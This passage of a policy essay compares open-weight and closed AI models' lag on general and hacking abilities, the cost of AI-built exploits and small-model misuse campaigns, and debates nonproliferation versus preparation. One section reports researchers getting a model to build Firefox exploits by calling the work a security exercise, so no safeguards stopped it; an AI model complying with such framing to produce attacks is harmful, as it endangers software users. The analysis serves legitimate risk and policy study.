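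Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that it could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and let only selected defenders use it, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the meantime. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But an outside estimate gives a similar lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported for Epoch AI in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before.

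Those months may be counted back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's" best open-weight model with closed models from six to seven months ago, and by October GLM-5.3 had been out for up to two months. If they counted from October, its lag at release was closer to five months, about the same as Anthropic's figure.

British and American government testers found a much wider gap that July for Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which a model receives a known vulnerability and has to develop a complete exploit for it. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, less than half the 76.2%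 average of the top American models. Converting that gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 32.2%.

The evidence for biology is thinner. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals, put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. AISI warns that its own estimate covers only hacking.

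### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI also tracks a general index built from many tests. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, gives the 90% interval as 7 to 11 points, or about three and a half to five and a half months at the same rate of progress. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated three months and 7 points, so the change between the two estimates is within the uncertainty.

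Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but it took its data from METR. It found that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

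| Source | Date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |

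Much of the spread comes from what each group tested. Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking and some unusual skills than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for a test of understanding photographs of half-built furniture. The rest of the spread comes from timing and the choice of models. An average over several months includes periods when the best open-weight model was already old, whereas a figure for the day of a release shows open-weight models at their strongest.

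The same differences make trends hard to read. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an Artificial Analysis index and shows the lag peaking at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, one month after the peak on the index.

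A forecast that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026 has already failed. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, made it in June 2026 by extending the trend line of a single index. He did not believe it himself, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index from the same company.

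### What could hide a larger gap

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have had a better model for months before releasing it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but released Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class, to the general public only in June. If Mythos Preview would have scored as well as Fable 5, then Ergo was about eight months behind Anthropic's best model rather than six.

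The hidden part of the lead can help others, depending on how the developer uses it. Anthropic used it to let defenders repair software. If a company keeps a model entirely internal, the public gets no extra time to prepare unless the company tells the authorities what the model can do.

Developers can also train a model to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* checked for this by comparing tests with public questions to tests with secret ones. Open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the nine public tests and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The two groups of tests may differ in other ways, such as difficulty, and roughly 110 results is a small sample for 17 tests. But if the private tests are the better guide, most published figures understate the lag by about four months.

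Safeguards cause a smaller distortion. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as customers receive them, with fallbacks. For Fable 5, this means that a weaker model answers some requests. Fallbacks can lower a closed model's score without making the underlying model less capable.

Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. The corrections matter to a hospital that needs to know whether it has four months or ten to repair its systems, but they do little to support the second claim about scale, at least for the abilities these tests measure.

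### From the data centre to the home computer

Some open-weight models are very large. Raschka's catalogue lists Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take 550 gigabytes of memory, more than twenty times what a good consumer graphics card has. Small actors who want to run the best open-weight models therefore have to rent computing power.

A second lag separates the closed frontier from models small enough to run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models which fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Its May 2026 data allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, scored 145 on the general index in February 2026, close to the 147 of OpenAI's o3 from ten months earlier. A compressed model of that size takes about 18 gigabytes, so it would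 fit on a 24-gigabyte card. But compression reduces accuracy somewhat, and the score has a wide margin of error, so the ten-month lag is only tentative evidence that the earlier finding still holds.

Renting has become cheaper even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year:

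**cost after t years = cost today ÷ 13^t**

At that rate, something that costs $100,000 today will cost less than $1,000 in under two years. Individual cases can differ widely from the average. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

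In AISI's tests, one hacking run on the simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro also got less far, so it is fairer to compare costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. On those, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these figures from advertised prices but ran the open-weight models with other suppliers, whose charges may differ. A lone attacker could afford even the most expensive model, so price hardly kept anyone from using the closed models. The important difference between closed and open-weight models is that the owners of closed models can refuse customers.

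### An exploit for $1,000

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for each of six Firefox releases in September and October 2026, at about $1,000 of computing per release. The work was more realistic than artificial test tasks and harder than the known break-ins, in which intruders relied largely on familiar weaknesses. Firefox has some 200 million users, and a user who only opened a malicious web page could have lost files and passwords. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt and needed 12 in the fastest case.

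The team told the model that the work was a security exercise, and no supplier's safeguards stopped it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in its published code but not yet in the version on users' computers. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that software makers deliver fixes faster. Firefox and Google's Chrome now get updates every week, which may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

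The $1,000 figure excludes the cost of developing the method. The team spent more than $100,000 on its work against Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. Spread over six releases, that is at least $17,000 each. A criminal who had to develop the method would pay something like this higher price, rather than the $1,000 it would cost with a finished system. A small company could afford either. Although the researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, they were specialists, and a beginner might have spent the $100,000 and got nothing.

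The team spent about as much on Chrome but got nothing. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Mozilla has also fixed an unpublished flaw that the attacks on the newest versions relied on, so the next exploit may cost more. The experiment shows that a small budget and a downloadable model were enough to exploit one major browser in the autumn of 2026. Closed frontier models would have gained that ability at the start of that year at the earliest.

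### Puri's study of small models

Developing Firefox exploits required one of the strongest open-weight models. Puri asked what people can do with much smaller models that have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri's finding that the model size needed for a fixed score fell about tenfold in a year is based on more than 5,000 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. He averaged each model's results on six tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. For a given score and date, he took the 25th percentile of the sizes of all models that had reached that score by then, so that one unusually good small model could not determine the result. The tenfold fall is for a score of 35%, and each test separately showed a similar trend. The paper appeared in January 2026, but Puri consulted many of his sources in May 2025, so the year he measured probably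 ended around then. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, and the trend may not hold for abilities that none of these models had.

Puri then simulated four harmful campaigns. He modelled them on real events to keep the numbers realistic.

| Campaign | Real event or practice behind it | Simulated output | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Theft of over $46 million from the company Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails | 15 to 30 days |
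| Disinformation | About 65,000 tweets by automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone calls that imitate a relative in distress | One spoken reply | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sexual extortion | Fake nudes made with DeepNude | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |

For each kind of output, he measured how much computing a small open-weight model used on a V100, an older data-centre chip. The computing speed that a campaign needs is then a simple division:

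**speed needed = total operations ÷ time available**

Puri repeated the calculation with many random combinations of settings, such as the size of the model and the length of the posts. He then widened the range by a factor of ten in each direction to allow for work he had left out and savings he had not considered. Ten V100s together were powerful enough for even the highest estimate. He writes that such a system would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay.

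The rule of two operations per parameter for each token gives an independent check. At the upper end of Puri's settings, the disinformation campaign produces 100,000 posts of 100 tokens with a 30-billion-parameter model. That takes 10^7 × 2 × (3 × 10^10) = 6 × 10^17 operations, not counting those needed to read the model's instructions. An A100 at full rated speed would need about half an hour. At a hundredth of that speed it would need just over two days, well within the 15 or more days available for the campaign.

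Puri argues that if governments lowered their thresholds enough to block the campaigns, they would also disrupt business and research. He compares the campaigns with five ordinary jobs: recognising objects for a self-driving car, predicting the structures of 559 proteins, transcribing calls, filtering out fraudulent emails and training a system that recommends products. He concludes that each job needs more computing than any of the campaigns.

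His figures do not support this for all five. He puts a day's transcription for a 20-seat call centre at no more than 10^14 operations and a day's email filtering at no more than 10^15. By the two-operations rule, even the smallest disinformation campaign his settings allow takes about 10^16. The email figure also contains an error, because 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million tokens, not 800,000. But the argument only requires some legitimate work to be as demanding as the campaigns, and there is plenty of such work. Puri puts the protein predictions at 10^17 to 10^18 operations and the recommendation system at 10^18 to 10^19. The largest disinformation campaign, at 6 × 10^17, is also about 17 million times smaller than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That threshold counts the computing used to train a model, while the people behind such a campaign would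 only be running one.

The weakest part of the study is the assumption that a model under 30 billion parameters is capable enough to run a campaign. Puri cites experiments in which people recognised fake faces and synthetic voices from small models only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and another in which a 7-billion-parameter model was as persuasive on politics as many larger ones. Each of these experiments tests only part of a campaign. For persuasive fraudulent emails, he relies on results from Claude 3.5, a closed model, and notes that several open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a public ranking. That ranking measures which answers users prefer, which may not predict success at fraud. Because small models are improving quickly, he expects any that are not yet good enough to become so soon.

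The simulation also counts only computing. It assumes that the fraudsters already have access to company email accounts, and the real botnet needed 13,000 accounts as well as its posts. An equal number of posts doesn't necessarily mean an equal effect. If stolen accounts are the scarce resource, cheap models remove a cost that was never the main obstacle, except for people who previously had to pay writers. This limits how much extra harm to expect from small models, but it doesn't strengthen the case for thresholds, because getting accounts doesn't require a computing cluster either.

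### What remains expensive

Developing leading abilities first is still very expensive, and the expense is rising. Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter was nearly $10 billion, ten million times the price of one of Epoch AI's Firefox exploits. Developers who follow need far less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-5 had scored only slightly higher on the general index less than six months earlier with about 11 times as much training compute, and Grok 4 had scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 with 86 times as much. Epoch AI labels its figures for both closed models speculative. The comparison with GPT-5 is more informative because Grok 4 seems to have been unusually inefficient.

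A fixed compute threshold can exclude models that are more capable than older ones above it. Epoch AI's data include training compute estimates for eight open-weight models from May 2025 to January 2026, all between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. All eight score well above the original GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Yet they fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so they would have been covered only if the Commission designated them individually.

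These models were still not the work of small actors. Training Kimi K2.5 would cost about $4 million at Heim and Koessler's price, or $7 million to $33 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions. Final training runs made up 12% and 23% of research computing at the two Chinese companies for which Denain and Wu had figures. If the share is similar at Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, the whole effort cost between $18 million and $270 million in computing alone. A group of ten people could not afford that, though a few dozen companies might spend that much and give the result away.

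Some followers may also have saved money by learning from the leaders' models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

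No published measurement settles this dispute, and both sides have an interest in what they claim. The answer affects how far the low training costs can be trusted. If the official is right, the $4 million for a model like Kimi K2.5 leaves out most of the cost of producing its abilities, which American companies had already paid. Those companies could then lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking distillation, or by withholding their best models from customers. These measures would have little effect if distillation helped only slightly.

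Small actors depend on large ones even more directly for model weights. Groups of volunteers and start-ups have trained models with tens of billions of parameters on computers linked over the internet, but these runs are far smaller than those of the leading developers. For nearly everyone else, the lag is short because Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Amazon and a few other companies choose to publish their models' weights. If they all stopped, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would grow by a day every day, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro during November 2026.

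## Theoretical models of whether the gap between large and small developers lasts

If developers stopped publishing weights, a small actor would have to train its own models, and might slowly catch up or fall further behind every year. Nobody has observed that situation, so researchers study it with theoretical models. They assume a relationship between computing power and capability, then calculate how the gap between large and small developers changes as computing gets cheaper.

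### Cheaper training helps everyone

Training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year, because chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

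They distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money, including the developers who were already ahead. Suppose that large companies, medium-sized companies and individuals each spend a constant amount on training, and a dangerous capability appears once a model reaches a certain level. The large companies get there first, then the medium-sized ones, then individuals. By the time individuals have the capability, the large companies have much more capable models.

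This reasoning supports the claim that reaching a capability first takes very large resources, and contradicts the claim that acquiring it later does too. But it assumes that performance depends mainly on compute. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they mention AlphaFold as a reason for caution. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. The developer with the most compute has no particular advantage in building a specialised tool that needs so little of it.

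When large developers reach a capability first, their lead gives defenders advance notice. A government that learns what the newest models can do could tighten controls on laboratory equipment or DNA orders before the capability spreads. Large developers can also use their better models for defence and run many more copies than an attacker could afford.

Several things can weaken this advantage. A developer may not notice what its model can do until the public is using it. A defensive system may need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which the law may forbid. Some technologies favour the attacker however good the defender's model is. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein predictor may not yield a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

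### When the gap closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will eventually catch up. They measure ability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, and use a published estimate of how loss falls with training compute C:

**loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

No amount of computing can bring the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. By their formula, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years. It then shrinks, because the bigger spender's loss is already close to 1.7 and has less and less room to fall.

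The timing is much less certain than the direction. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks only after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the gap is large a "governance window", in which rules can target a few developers and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models. They add that the same period lets a small group accumulate power.

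Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models at any price, but large companies sell many of the cheap models, so this is weak evidence of what a small developer could train. When the researchers used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they judged the data inconclusive.

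### Measures with and without a ceiling

All three also worked on a follow-up. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures ability. They use effective compute, which counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra computing. Let P(C) be a model's performance at effective compute C, on a measure that never falls as C rises. Two developers start at the same level, C₀. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor of *a* each year, and the other's by a larger factor, *b*. After *t* years, the gap between them is:

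**gap = P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)**

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero for every starting level and every pair of growth factors above 1, and "mighty" otherwise. On a mighty measure, the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant size.

Any measure with an upper bound is provably meek, meaning that the gap between the two developers' scores must disappear, because both scores keep rising towards the same limit. This holds for every test marked out of 100, however much faster one developer's computing power grows.

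A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows extremely slowly. Provided its growth is regular enough, the exact condition is:

**P(C) ÷ log log C → 0 as C grows**

The double logarithm marks the boundary because, when both developers' effective compute grows exponentially, it makes the gap between them settle at a constant. The logarithms of their effective compute are roughly t × log b and t × log a, so the ratio of these logarithms settles at log b ÷ log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. Hardly any useful measure grows more slowly than this. Between 10^25 and 10^26, the European and Californian thresholds, log log C rises only from 4.05 to 4.09 in natural logarithms. In practice, then, whether the gap closes depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

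Two models can be far apart in effective compute but close in success rate, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Effective compute, C, starts at 1 for both models and grows 6-fold a year on a fixed budget and 18-fold a year at the frontier. Each model's error rate is C^(−0.3). After five years, the fixed-budget model has C = 6^5 = 7,776 and an error rate of 0.068, while the frontier model has C = 18^5, or about 1.9 million, and an error rate of 0.013. The frontier model has 243 times as much effective compute, and its success rate is 0.055 higher.

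The length of task a model can handle, by contrast, is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ error if each step can go wrong independently. A model that makes a fifth as many errors can then complete a task about five times as long with the same chance of success. The approximation is poor for the high error rates of the first years.

| Years | Success rate, fixed budget | Success rate, frontier | Gap in success rate | Ratio of task lengths |
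|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 58% | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 66% | 82% | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 93.2% | 98.7% | 0.055 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 99.98% | 0.004 | 27 |

By year ten, someone who checks a model's work after every step would hardly notice the difference, but the frontier model would be far more useful to someone who wants it to work alone for weeks.

Fogelson and colleagues make a similar calculation with estimates from real data. They use growth rates of about 3.8-fold a year for a developer who keeps to GPT-4's 2023 budget and 11.4-fold a year for the frontier. By their formulas, the gap in success on a one-hour task is about 26 percentage points after five years and under 3 after ten, while the ratio of task lengths rises from about 15 at five years to over 200 at ten. They describe these as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

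On the same figures, the fixed-budget developer is four and a half years behind after ten years, so the delay keeps growing even as the gap in test scores closes. The measured lags of a few months don't contradict this, because they describe companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, whose budgets are far from fixed at a small actor's level.

### Fixed levels of skill and active opponents

Chess programs show why both kinds of measure matter. A cheap phone can now beat any human champion, so the gap between a phone and a supercomputer has closed when the task is beating people. The supercomputer would still have the advantage in a match between the two.

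Some harms need only a fixed level of skill, as beating a human champion does. Once a model reaches that level, further improvement adds little to the danger. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include reproducing a known software flaw, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon.

In the example above, suppose a harmful task becomes practical at a 90% success rate. The frontier developer reaches that rate after 2.7 years and the fixed-budget developer after 4.3, which leaves 1.6 years to prepare. If the task needs a 99% success rate, they take 5.3 and 8.6 years, and the delay is about twice as long. Small actors thus take longer to catch up on a more demanding capability, but they eventually reach it.

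Other harms depend on beating an opponent who is also improving. A standard model of games gives each player a strength:

**chance of winning = own strength ÷ (own strength + opponent's strength)**

If strength is proportional to the task lengths in the table, an attacker on a fixed budget beats a frontier defender 42% of the time after one year, 16% after five and 4% after ten, even though the attacker's models improve throughout.

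That result is reassuring only if the defender uses a frontier model and attack and defence draw on the same skill. Fogelson and colleagues warn that attack and defence may need different skills, since finding a flaw and repairing it are different jobs. Attackers also choose their targets. The agents that broke into Taiwanese government systems relied on weak passwords and bad configuration, which don't improve just because frontier models do. The same attacker can therefore face an active defender at a large bank but only fixed defences at a school.

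### What these models leave out

The theorem describes the very long run and gives no date. Fogelson and colleagues stress that gaps on meek measures usually grow before they shrink, so the leaders' advantage could look permanent to regulators for many years. They also assume that both developers benefit equally from new algorithms. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, small developers will catch up more slowly, though some shared progress is enough for the theorem to hold eventually. If the leaders' revenue stops growing fast enough to pay for larger training runs, the gap in computing may itself shrink.

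Winner-take-all contests don't fit the framework, because their outcome depends on several developers' abilities at once. The team also didn't work out what happens when one developer has growing budgets for both training and running its models, as the leading companies do.

Gundlach and colleagues have a more basic doubt about whether their conclusion applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Their argument assumes that models run out of things to learn from imitating human text, but these models can acquire skills that no human text contains. Developers now rely heavily on such training, so this doubt is serious. A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. For example, learning arithmetic barely lowers a model's loss, because very little text requires it, but makes the model much more useful.

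None of the calculations includes published weights, so the long delays they predict apply to a small actor that has to train everything itself.

### Gains made after training

A small actor can also get more out of a model that somebody else trained. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three kinds of improvement that don't require a better underlying model.

Inference gain comes from spending more compute on each answer, such as by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The user must be able to tell which attempt worked. This is easy for a software exploit but hard for a laboratory procedure. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when it used a newer technique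 for combining attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate instructions and programs that coordinate several copies. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Building a good system takes expertise, but anyone who has the design can copy it for free.

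Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or special equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training would have. They mainly have governments in mind, and few small actors own anything comparable. But Clearview's collection of scraped faces similarly improved an otherwise ordinary recognition algorithm.

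These gains weaken rules that rely on testing a model before release, because the developer can't test every system that users will later build with it. Compute thresholds also miss these gains, because they count only the compute used in training. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in shifting some responsibility from model developers to others. But their argument is consistent with the hacking cases, in which freely available agent programs turned general-purpose models into attack tools.

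They concede that rules on models still matter. Most of the impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and clever software can't make a very weak model dangerous. They want other rules to complement those on models. They answer the objection that the model remains the limiting factor by arguing that the models anyone can get keep improving, so more people can build something dangerous even if the best systems still come from large companies.

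Large developers can apply the same post-training improvements with far more computing power, so these improvements don't necessarily narrow the gap. But they do make it harder to infer from a model's training what a small actor will be able to do with it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test what someone with given resources could achieve in a given time, rather than look for a model's absolute limit. They also consider having cloud companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, but doubt that this would be legally and commercially workable on the necessary scale.

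### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If dangerous capabilities eventually reach everyone, the worst case is a capability that lets a few people kill millions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from the economy. A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom considers this good luck that may not be repeated with other inventions.

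Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, the world has no reliable way to solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

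The danger depends on how easy a destructive act is and how much harm it does. Bostrom thinks civilisation might survive if five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. If the same effort produced a disease able to kill billions, a single success would be enough to destroy civilisation.

The effect of wider access is simple to calculate:

**expected number of attackers = people able to do it × share of them willing to do it**

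Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number of attackers is 0.01 if 10,000 specialists can use a method and 100 if 100 million people can. This calculation assumes that skilled people are as willing as anyone else, but they may be more or less willing.

Bostrom argues that to protect against every such invention, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 a person per year this would cost less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question.

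*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objects that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers. It also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases. The lack of data on this trend is weak evidence against a sudden discovery, because the imaginary nuclear bomb would have given no gradual warning. But it is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence before accepting universal surveillance, whose downsides would be certain and immediate.

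### The case for limiting spread

A less drastic response, often called nonproliferation, is to keep most people from getting access to dangerous models. Its supporters reason that some terrorists will certainly try to use AI, that society can't reliably stop them, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions. They therefore want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards to block harmful requests. The argument is most persuasive where attackers have a lasting advantage, because more time to prepare would not produce an adequate defence.

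*Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip could record what the chip does or enforce rules. For example, the processor could prevent the chip from running outside an approved location or without a regularly renewed licence, so a stolen chip would soon stop working.

But a chip can't detect a user's intent, since a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie also expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of computing outside the system, and that the rules could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Their proposal could restrain a government or company that needs thousands of chips, but it would barely affect someone running a downloaded model at home.

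In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that this weakness gets worse with time. Tracking the most advanced models is feasible because they always need enormous resources. But restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, becomes harder every year as the cost of reaching it falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of soil. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Fogelson and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion for harms that need only a fixed level of skill.

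Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University add, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They expect a government serious about nonproliferation to extend controls from chips to open-weight models, then to online access and perhaps to research, though a single breakthrough in cheap training could still defeat the effort.

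These are good arguments against trying to limit spread forever, but weaker arguments against delaying it. Toner herself supports keeping new capabilities private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She also finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. The remaining disagreement with them is mostly about how to use the delay.

### The case for preparing

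Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. For hacking, she suggests using this time to help operators of essential services improve their security and to build the newest models into defensive software. For biology, her suggestions include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks earlier, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many diseases. Many of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI and against natural epidemics.

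*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) treats preparation as a continuous process in which society identifies and assesses a risk, looks for possible responses, carries out the appropriate ones and measures whether they worked. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Measuring the results matters because a government can use up the whole buffer on programmes that don't reduce the danger.

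Kapoor and Narayanan find a precedent in tools that automatically search software for flaws. These tools have for years found flaws far better than unaided people can, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the wider history of computer security is less reassuring. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids could go through a similar period now, and a failed hospital system does more damage than a shopping site being offline for a day.

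The main difficulty with preparing is speed. A browser maker can respond within the lags measured for hacking, but a hospital that replaces equipment once a decade can't. Toner admits that several new threats within a few years could overwhelm any such effort. Preparing and delaying therefore depend on each other, since a delay achieves little if nobody uses it to prepare, and many repairs need more time than the present lag allows.

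Governments also have political reasons to neglect resilience. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, but the reasons they give for why the United States is bad at it are also reasons to doubt that preparation will happen in time.

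Some harms don't allow much preparation. People can't change their faces or take back photographs that someone has already copied, whereas a software company can send every user a fix for a flaw. Once a face search engine works well enough to identify a stranger, the authorities' main remaining option is to act against whoever runs it.

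## What happened when authorities acted against small developers

Authorities and victims have acted against Clearview since 2020, mostly under privacy laws that apply to companies of any size. The amount of computing power the company used has made no difference. Their difficulty has been getting hold of its money, managers or customers.

### The European fines

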